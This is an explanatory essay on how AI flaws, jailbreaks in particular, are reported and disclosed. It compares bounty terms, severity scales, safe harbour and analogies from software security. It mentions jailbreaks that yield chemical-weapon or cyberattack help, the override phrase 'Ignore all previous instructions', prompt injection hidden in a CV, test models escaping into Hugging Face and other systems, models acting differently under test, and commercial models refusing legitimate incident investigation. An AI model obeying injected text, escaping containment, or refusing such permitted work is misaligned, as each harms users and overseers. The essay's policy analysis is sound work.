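METR's staff worked inside Anthropic by invitation. Most people who find a dangerous flaw in an AI model have no such access and find it in a product already on sale. Many of these flaws are jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a wide variety of harmful requests. The broader term "AI flaw" means a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It also covers inventing facts and discriminating against job applicants.

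### One jailbreak, three companies

Suppose Ines, years after Postrider, tests chatbots in her spare time. She finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from three invented companies, Arden, Brill and Calder. All three give her what look like instructions for making a chemical weapon. She isn't a chemist, so she can't tell whether they would work, but she wants the companies to check before anyone else does.

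A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model first has to find out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, and several public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. Many of the researchers they spoke to had not known about the companies' reporting channels, and even fewer AI researchers knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

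The 12 systems differed widely. Three let people report anonymously, nine offered a way to make a report public, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The shortest form, which OpenAI used on the Bugcrowd platform, had 7 fields, and the longest, MITRE's, had 53. A long form discourages people from reporting, but a short one may leave out what the company needs to reproduce the flaw. For a flaw in Anthropic's Claude, for example, the company may need to know which version the finder used and whether they reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the finder to give the other details in a free-text box. Recipients also wanted to know whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked.

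Ines has to make three separate reports. Arden runs a bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so she must apply, wait for acceptance and sign a confidentiality agreement before she can submit anything. Brill leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty and relies on buttons in the product, as Google does. The buttons let her mark an answer as unsafe but not explain how she got it. Calder gives an email address, and when she writes to it she gets an automatic reply.

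Calder's reply is based on a real one. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025. The message included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response. This is one report to one company, but Barton-Cooper sent it to the address the company gives for problems with its models.

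If Ines signs Arden's agreement, she may lose the right to warn Brill and Calder. If she doesn't sign, she can post the jailbreak on social media, as many people already do with theirs, but then anyone who wants a weapon can try it until all three companies have fixed it.

### What 264 vendors accept

Brill's exclusion of jailbreaks is common. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell substantial AI products, which they took from lists kept by the market analysts Gartner. They sorted the companies into three groups:

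| Group | Companies | Share | Typical member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive: explains which AI flaws it accepts | 46 | 17% | Model provider |
| Silent: takes reports but does not mention AI flaws | 115 | 44% | Maker of an app that uses generative AI |
| Restrictive: rejects AI flaws or has no channel | 103 | 39% | Data science company |

Of the 264 companies, 96 had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind. These companies must make up nearly all of the "restrictive" group, although that label suggests a decision to turn AI reports away. Many AI companies are young, and Piao and colleagues think they have put growth ahead of security procedures.

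Of the company policies that addressed AI flaws, 90 per cent accepted reports of model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by studying its answers. Only 27 per cent accepted reports of jailbreaks, and 17 per cent accepted reports of hallucinations, which are facts a model invents. Extraction mainly harms the company that owns the model, whereas a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon mainly harms people who may never have used the model.

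Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly recorded incidents. Most concerned harmful or false content, which the policies tended to exclude. The records come from journalists, users and researchers, so they probably miss technical attacks that nobody outside the company noticed. Even so, the policies don't clearly cover many of the problems that the public notices.

### Silence without an end date

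Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave complain that many companies offer no official way to report a jailbreak, that those that do impose confidentiality with no end date, and that the companies grade the reports themselves by standards they don't publish. Both have an interest in better reporting channels, since Barton-Cooper hunts for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for companies including OpenAI.

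The evidence on confidentiality is the strongest because it comes from the programmes' own terms. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement makes all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. Neither clearly allows a finder to tell a second company that its model has the same flaw. CERT/CC, by contrast, sets a deadline for public disclosure and can warn every affected vendor.

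Barton-Cooper and Gleave's first complaint, that people outside the bounties have no safe way to report, is slightly overstated in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 does not reward jailbreaks, but it gives an email address for reporting them and does not mention a confidentiality agreement for people who use it. Anthropic offered a similar address when it announced its invitation-only bounty in 2024. Ines could use such an address without signing anything, but she would still have to hope that somebody read her message, as she did with Calder.

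Gleave does not have that problem, since he knows people at many of the companies. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor.

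Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some companies don't reply because they fear lawsuits. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger, and someone harmed later could use that record in court. They cite legal scholars who warned of this in 2024. This motive is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it kept any company from replying, and an overworked team or a neglected inbox would look the same from outside.

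Anthropic sets firmer disclosure dates for flaws it finds in other people's software than for flaws others find in its own systems. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that the company was cutting its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws it finds in other people's software, and to 45 for the rest. But its bounty policy asks people who find ordinary security flaws in Anthropic's systems to stay silent until the company gives written confirmation, and sets no deadline for that confirmation. A weakness in a model may well take longer than 30 days to fix, but that does not explain why a flaw in Anthropic's ordinary code should have no deadline when the same flaw in another company's code would have one.

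### Why companies exclude jailbreaks or keep them secret

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because it believes that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It therefore prefers users to report jailbreaks through the buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

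Both descriptions fit some flaws. No single repair will stop a model from inventing facts or flattering its users. Companies can do more about jailbreaks, although they can't expect to eliminate them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in June that no model generalises perfectly from the examples used to train its defences, so some jailbreaks will still work, but that good defences can make attacks much harder. Google's argument supports giving companies more time before publication, but it doesn't justify making Ines report a chemical weapons jailbreak with a thumbs-down button, because Google would need to know the method however long the repair took.

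The case for confidentiality is much stronger when the flaw concerns weapons. Administrators could use what they read on Bugtraq to protect their own servers, but someone who reads a working jailbreak for weapons advice cannot repair Arden's model, and few people have a defensive use for the advice it produces. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks to plan attacks and design explosives. Once developers release a model for anyone to download, it can never be repaired, because old copies keep working.

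People who favour publication accept much of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they object to a ban on disclosing anything else. They want finders to be able to tell governments and other affected companies straight away, and to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed.

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models as an outsider, has written its own disclosure rules, much as Rain Forest Puppy did in 2000. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, Transluce generally tells the developer first about a serious security flaw and publishes within 60 days. It counts universal jailbreaks as security flaws. For problems such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case whether to give advance notice, based partly on whether the public would be safer knowing, since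 consumers can choose another product. It may withhold details that would help someone make a weapon, and may give no warning to a developer that offers researchers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against them.

That last rule gives companies a reason to treat finders well, but it could leave a badly behaved company's users exposed for longer. If Transluce has signed a confidentiality agreement to get special access to a model, that agreement overrides its rules. An evaluator that depends on such access therefore has less freedom than its published policy suggests.

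### An open programme for cyberattacks, a closed one for weapons

In mid-2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak that let it help with cyberattacks. When the model returned, Anthropic invited security researchers to report further jailbreaks of this kind through HackerOne. The terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, differ sharply from those of its weapons bounty:

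| | Cyberattack jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Weapons jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts |
| Payment | None | Bounty |
| Confidentiality agreement | No | Yes |
| Telling other affected companies | Allowed | Unclear |
| Publication | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the size of the risk. The timing supports them, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the government had acted. But the two subjects also differ in how many people can use a finding to protect against harm. Thousands of companies defend computer networks and can prepare for an attack they know about, while hardly anyone outside government can prepare for a particular chemical weapon. This could justify stricter rules on publication,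 but it doesn't justify stopping Ines from warning Brill and Calder in private.

Some of the secrecy in the weapons programme also had a commercial or practical purpose. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, a follow-up to the 2024 bounty, Anthropic asked participants to attack safeguards it had not yet released. Companies usually ask testers to keep quiet about an unreleased product, but the reason for doing so weakens once the product is on sale.

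Another drawback of the open programme is that it doesn't pay. OpenAI's main bug bounty will now pay up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, November 2026). According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak if there are no legitimate and well-paid channels.

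### A scale for severity

The Fable 5 episode also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Quartz, 2026). The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

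The assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions. The first is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If it takes them no further, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. The others are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of the jailbreak. The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The company may raise that level, for example if it has no quick fix, but may not lower it.

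Because the scale measures added danger, the same model behaviour can get different scores at different times. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

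On the question about how easily attackers can get the jailbreak, a method that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores zero, while one that is already public gets the maximum. Ines could therefore raise the severity of her own finding by publishing it. This scoring is reasonable for measuring immediate risk, but a company should not treat a low score as proof that the underlying weakness is small, since the method may not stay secret.

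Ines's jailbreak would not get a score, because the draft covers only cyberattacks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, proposed its own system, modelled on CVSS, the scale for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists similar criteria: added capability, scope and ease of use. A common scale would let Arden and Brill compare their findings, but the complaint about self-grading would remain as long as each company scored its own model. And if only one company had seen the report, no one could compare scores for the same jailbreak, as the CVSS experts did for software flaws.

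### Safe harbour for people who test models

Ines may have broken the companies' rules just by looking for the flaw, because their usage policies generally forbid attempts to get harmful answers. A company could sue her or close her account, which she needs to continue her research.

A safe harbour is supposed to remove that risk, but companies wrote most of theirs for ordinary security research. In its public bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules, but it decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith. The promise doesn't mention account bans. It protects vulnerability research done under the policy, and jailbreaks are out of the policy's scope. A cautious lawyer would therefore not tell Ines that it protects her, even though Anthropic invites her in the same policy to email it about jailbreaks.

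In 2024 researchers asked for a new exemption from the DMCA, the law that the record industry had used against Edward Felten, so that they could test AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress refused that October, on the Copyright Office's recommendation. The office accepted that the research was valuable. But it concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own services rather than from the DMCA, so an exemption would not, for example, stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

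The officials' reasoning is fair within its limits, and they did not decide that testing a model breaks copyright law. But their refusal left researchers dependent on promises that each company writes and can change. The older exemption for good-faith security research remained, though it did not clearly cover research on bias or dangerous advice.

Some evidence is illegal to hold, no matter what a company promises. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher who saves the image as proof or attaches it to a report may be committing a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems gave guidance on this.

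### One form for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free tool meant to let someone like Ines replace some of her separate reports with one. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops the ordinary process and directs the person to the proper authorities. Ines answers no, yes and no, so the form leaves out questions that apply only to past incidents.

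Ines names the three models and describes what happened. Only six fields are required, but she can fill in as many as 30. This was a compromise between the finders the team consulted, who wanted a short form, and the companies, which wanted a detailed one. The software then suggests recipients, in this case Arden, Brill, Calder and a coordinator such as CERT/CC. She can pick from these and send the report to all of her picks at once, or download it and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.

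The report arrives in a standard format that the recipients' systems can read and convert, so CERT/CC does not have to retype what Ines wrote for Arden. Under this design, developers get the full technical details, while public incident databases get only what is safe to publish. If Ines had used the old route and stopped after Arden, the other two companies might never have heard about the flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors. Some sharing may happen privately, since members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes what the agreement covers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

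FLARE-AI can't make recipients act on the reports it delivers. It sends some reports to recipients' official email addresses, so Ines's message to Calder might reach the same inbox and get the same automatic reply. Using FLARE-AI also doesn't release her from an agreement she has signed with Arden. Sending a dangerous method to more people makes a leak more likely, as CERT/CC learned in 2003.

Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. In the early tests, security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. This helped improve the wording but could not show whether people would use the form unprompted. Some of the researchers warned that slightly altered versions of one jailbreak could flood the system. AI-written reports have already flooded bounty programmes for ordinary software, and a form that reaches several companies at once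 would spread the problem.

### A clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would take reports all year, check who submitted them, and grade each one against a standard that all the frontier laboratories had helped to write. Outside specialists would examine the models' answers, so a chemist could tell Ines whether the instructions she got were dangerous. The clearing house would warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would credit the finder, pay a bounty funded by the laboratories, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

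They present CERT/CC as the precedent, and it did solve a similar problem by giving finders one place to call. But DARPA initially funded CERT/CC, whereas this body would rely on the laboratories for at least its bounties. If Calder could withdraw its money after a harsh grade, the grader would have a reason to be lenient. A compulsory fixed fee for every large developer would reduce that danger. Checking identities would also exclude people who want to stay anonymous, perhaps because they work for the company whose model they are reporting.

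Companies could make some improvements without waiting for a new organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to limit their confidentiality agreements, publish their grading standards, let an independent expert hear appeals, and keep programmes open all year instead of for a month or two.

CNAS would give more of the work to the US government, which would collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally, judge their severity and decide how to respond. Under its proposal, model providers would meet monthly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA. The government can fund an office to do this and make companies listen. But it can also take a model off the market, as it did with Fable 5, which might make companies less willing to report flaws in their own models. Foreign developers and finders may not want to send their best jailbreaks to an American intelligence agency either.

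A clearing house, whoever ran it, would have less power to get a weapons flaw fixed than CERT/CC has with a software flaw. CERT/CC can put pressure on a vendor by publishing the flaw, but if Calder ignored Ines's jailbreak, no responsible body could publish the method. The clearing house could announce that Calder had left a critical flaw open for 60 days. This would inform customers and regulators without revealing how to make the weapon, but it would also show attackers which company's model to try.

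## Where the comparison between software security and AI safety holds and fails

AI researchers were borrowing rules from computer security years before anyone proposed a clearing house for jailbreaks. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that withholding it was futile. One of them also drew on computer security, pointing out that software flaws often stay secret for only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that rules that suit software may not suit AI.

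Whether they do depends on the lesson, because each one relies on different facts about software:

| Lesson from software security | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should test products without asking | They can get hold of the product |
| A public list should name each flaw, and bounties should pay for it | People can agree on whether a flaw exists |
| Finders should publish after a deadline | The vendor can repair the flaw in time, and publication helps defenders more than attackers |
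| One coordinator should take reports | Several companies share the same flaws |
| Public criticism makes vendors improve | Customers can see the harm and go elsewhere |

### Access

Ines had her own copy of Postrider to test, but the strongest AI models run only on their makers' computers. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that users often cannot tell which version of a model they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it. If the company then denies the problem existed, the person who found it may have no way to prove that it did.

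Outsiders have long had limited access to some software, too. In 2004 the security specialist Dave Aitel argued on the Full-Disclosure list that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, replied that this was not true when the program runs on somebody else's system. Much of today's software runs that way, and bug bounties give outsiders permission to test it. Limited access therefore separates AI from the software of the 1990s more than from today's software.

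Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, restore most of what Ines had. A tester needs no account, can study the model's inner workings and can keep the same version indefinitely. These models also helped in an emergency in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack because they could not tell an investigator from an intruder. *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the staff instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. They worked through about 17,600 of the attacker's actions in hours rather than days.

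Some of what outsiders learn from open-weight models also applies to closed ones. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites "universal" attacks that worked on many different models. A tendency to deceive may depend on how one company trained one model, so studying open-weight models reveals less about whether a closed model has it.

### Proof

An exploit either works or it does not, but a tendency to deceive might appear in three conversations out of a hundred, and each might have an innocent explanation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", such as deliberately misleading people or pursuing goals that nobody set, with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language. It criticises the reliance on anecdotes and calls for control conditions and clearer theories, but does not dismiss the risk.

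Ordinary errors raise a similar problem. Users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so Cattell and colleagues think a report of one missed message is of little use, but a method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting. For cases in between, somebody has to decide how many errors count as a flaw. A company can reject a valid report by saying that its system is working within normal limits, and outsiders cannot check that claim.

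Software flaws were not always clear-cut either. CVE's board could not agree whether the finger service was a vulnerability, and vendors dismissed real flaws as theoretical. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), a paper from CERT/CC's parent institute, considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. It noted that CVE had no strict definition of a vulnerability and had already numbered a flaw that lay in the mathematics of MD5, a hashing method, rather than in one product.

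CVE has assigned numbers to a few flaws in AI models, but not consistently. One number covers a flaw in a system from the security company Proofpoint that could let an outsider build a working copy of its model. When researchers found a way past another company's malware detector, CERT/CC issued a notice, but the flaw got no CVE number.

Jailbreaks are easier to prove than tendencies such as deception, because the finder can give the company the prompt to run. Bounties and numbered lists of known flaws therefore suit jailbreaks fairly well. Showing that a model tends to deceive requires repeated experiments with comparison groups, which universities are better equipped to run than mailing lists or bounty platforms are.

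Security researchers have relevant experience with software that behaves differently when it is being watched. Malicious programs often check whether they are running on an analyst's test machine, and much Russian ransomware does nothing on a computer with a Cyrillic keyboard. Williams-King and colleagues argue that a model could likewise behave well whenever it detects a test. If so, passing even a carefully designed test is weak evidence of safety.

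### Repair

Halden repaired Postrider by adding one check, but AI developers rarely have a faulty line of code to correct, because training data shapes a model's behaviour. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes a competition to protect programs that label images from tiny alterations that fool them. The winning entry dropped from 79 to 62 per cent accuracy and used more than a billion images in its extra training, yet the alterations still fooled it more than half the time. Fixing one weakness can also worsen another. A defence that stops an attacker from hiding a tank in a picture may make it easier to fake one.

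Cost can rule out a repair too. OpenAI once left a known bug in GPT-3 because it did not think the bug was serious enough to justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Companies can instead adjust a finished model with a smaller round of training, but this often blocks only the attacks they already know about. According to Williams-King and colleagues, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months, until July 2024.

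David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to stop. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the commands and the user's text separately. A language model, however, receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. A job applicant can therefore hide the words "approve this CV" in a document, and the recruiter's model may follow that instruction. David C thinks nobody may ever fully fix this and recommends limiting the damage. For instance, a model that reads a stranger's email should have no more powers than the stranger.

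But security also spent decades patching one flaw at a time. Postrider's missing check belongs to a family of memory errors that, according to Williams-King and colleagues, still accounts for about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities. Programmers can avoid nearly all of these errors by using a memory-safe language, which is designed to prevent them. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that AI developers should also design safety in from the start. That is a better lesson than patching flaws one by one. However, memory-safe languages already exist, while the recommended AI designs were still research proposals.

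A publication deadline works less well if the company cannot fix the flaw by then. The deadline can still make the company limit the damage and warn its users, and Lohn and Hoffman want disclosure to focus more on users for this reason. AI companies can also distribute repairs more easily than Halden can. If Arden finds a repair for the model behind its chatbot, it can install the repair for every user at once, while Halden has to wait for thousands of schools and banks to install its updates.

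### Harm from publication

Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, told the Full-Disclosure list that both clichés are often wrong. Swire's model depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the four combinations, which Swire named after the settings where they are typical:

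| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: publication makes little difference | Military: keep it secret |

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an earlier draft by Swire, explains why secrecy so often fails for software. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first burglar, but the burglar's friends will walk around it. Suppose a program has twelve weak points and its designer sets traps at eleven, so that a wrong move freezes the program for good. An attacker with a single copy will probably fail, but one with many copies can keep trying until an attempt works, then tell everyone online which route is safe. Secrecy works best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it or cannot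 tell others what they learned.

By that reasoning, companies cannot rely on keeping jailbreaks secret, since attempts take little effort and people share the results. However, the model ranks each effect only as high or low, so it is little help in a close case. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) called it "semi-mathematical" for this reason.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI differs from software mainly in what defenders can do with disclosed information. A vendor can often patch a program in weeks. But criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

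Biosecurity, the effort to prevent dangerous outbreaks, shows how much the rules can differ when defence is hard. Computer security specialists like to break whatever system they are given and write up exactly how they did it, while people who worry about engineered pandemics discourage each other from even looking for new ways to cause one. There is no vendor to tell, a vaccine can take years, and some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Physical locks fall in between. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called this irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

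Weapons jailbreaks belong in Swire's military category because few readers could use them for defence, while jailbreaks for cyberattacks fit his information sharing category better. The case for secrecy is weakest when a model misbehaves without anyone prompting it to. Biologists who study natural diseases publish freely, because a virus cannot learn from their papers. Similarly, a report that a model deceives its users gives an attacker little help, while users and other developers can act on it. Some people want safety research kept confidential because of the danger from weapons jailbreaks, which is a good argument for keeping those jailbreaks secret but does not apply to reports of unprompted misbehaviour.

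### The market

Software has thousands of vendors, but only a handful of laboratories develop frontier AI. Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is good for society. With so few companies, each also has more power over its critics. If one laboratory bans a researcher, they can no longer study a large part of the field, and a researcher who offends several may have no potential employers left.

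However, the best-known disputes over software also involved a dominant company. The L0pht, Bugtraq's subscribers and Dan Geer criticised Microsoft when most customers had no easy alternative to Windows. The frontier AI laboratories compete, so a customer who dislikes one model can usually switch to another. In this respect, public criticism could work at least as well against an AI laboratory as it did against Microsoft.

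Because there are few laboratories, a coordinator also needs only a few contacts to reach them all. But thousands of other companies build products on the same models and may inherit their flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a centre that labels each report, so that Meta could subscribe to all reports about its model Llama 3.3 and a government agency to all reports about cyberattacks. CERT/CC's experience of warning many vendors at once is useful here. Longpre and colleagues point to Vultron, a formal scheme from 2022 for coordinating cases that involve several vendors.

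### Evidence

By 2002 Microsoft's customers had learned from worms how expensive insecure software was. Programmers also learned from repeated attacks what to fix. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. David C credits a decade of break-ins with producing the safer methods that have made it rare.

*Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, doubts that AI safety will get as many chances to learn as software security did. The writer tested one organisation every year and kept reporting the same flaw, because the organisation blocked each example instead of removing the cause. The software industry needed many such examples before it understood the right solution. The writer fears that the first serious failure of a very powerful AI could kill everyone. Someone who thinks that unlikely will expect AI developers to learn from their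 mistakes much as programmers did.

Some real incidents have now occurred. According to Ivezic, the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face escaped from a hacking test by using an unknown flaw in another company's software. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the test machines connected to the internet. Like the Morris worm, these were experiments that went beyond their intended limits. They are good evidence that models can break into real systems and that companies contained the models badly, but they do not settle whether models scheme.

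The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed it until July. Aitel made a related point against Swire on Full Disclosure in 2004, asking, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" People may not notice stolen data as they would a stolen chair. The public learned about many break-ins only because laws, starting with California's in 2002, made companies report them. Legislators therefore helped create the public record of attacks on software, and they could require AI companies to report incidents too. Ivezic adds that such a law would also have to require monitoring, because a company cannot report what it has not detected.

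### Other models for AI safety

Ivezic, a security consultant, makes the broadest case for copying software security. He argues that its institutions succeeded in "making the vendor's judgment no longer the only judgment that counted", even though they never produced perfect security. He wants public bodies to inspect the firms that evaluate AI, as the payment card industry inspects its security assessors. Most of the differences between software and AI don't weaken this proposal, because an inspector can check who paid an evaluator and whether a test machine was connected to the internet even if nobody can repair the model.

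Bug bounties need more adapting. In 2022, researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League studied whether bounties could uncover harms such as biased decisions. They found that bounty platforms tend to favour the companies that pay them, for instance on whether a report becomes public. They also warned against recruiting only people with technical skills, because someone who has suffered from a biased system may understand the harm better than a programmer.

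*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on industrial disasters instead. It rejects the idea that AI is too new for existing safety science, and objects to concentrating on hypothetical future catastrophes. It argues that testing a model on its own cannot establish safety, because safety depends on a whole organisation, including its deadlines, incentives and habits. People at NASA and its contractors knew about the faulty seals before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, but the organisation did not act on what they knew.

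This approach covers failures that a bug report would miss. One American health care model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same conditions because they had received less care, so the model underestimated their needs. Its designers had even been looking for bias. Because the software worked as they intended, someone like Ines would have had no broken component to report.

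The L0pht's hackers needed only a copy of Windows to find flaws in it, but investigating an organisation requires access to its records and staff, which outsiders seldom get without legal powers or the company's consent. Regulators also have to question what companies tell them. Boeing argued that a new system in its 737 MAX airliner was safe because a similar one had worked in a military tanker, although the two differed in important ways. After fatal crashes, the whole fleet stopped flying for more than a year. An AI laboratory would make the same argument if it cited an earlier model's good record as proof that a more capable one was safe.
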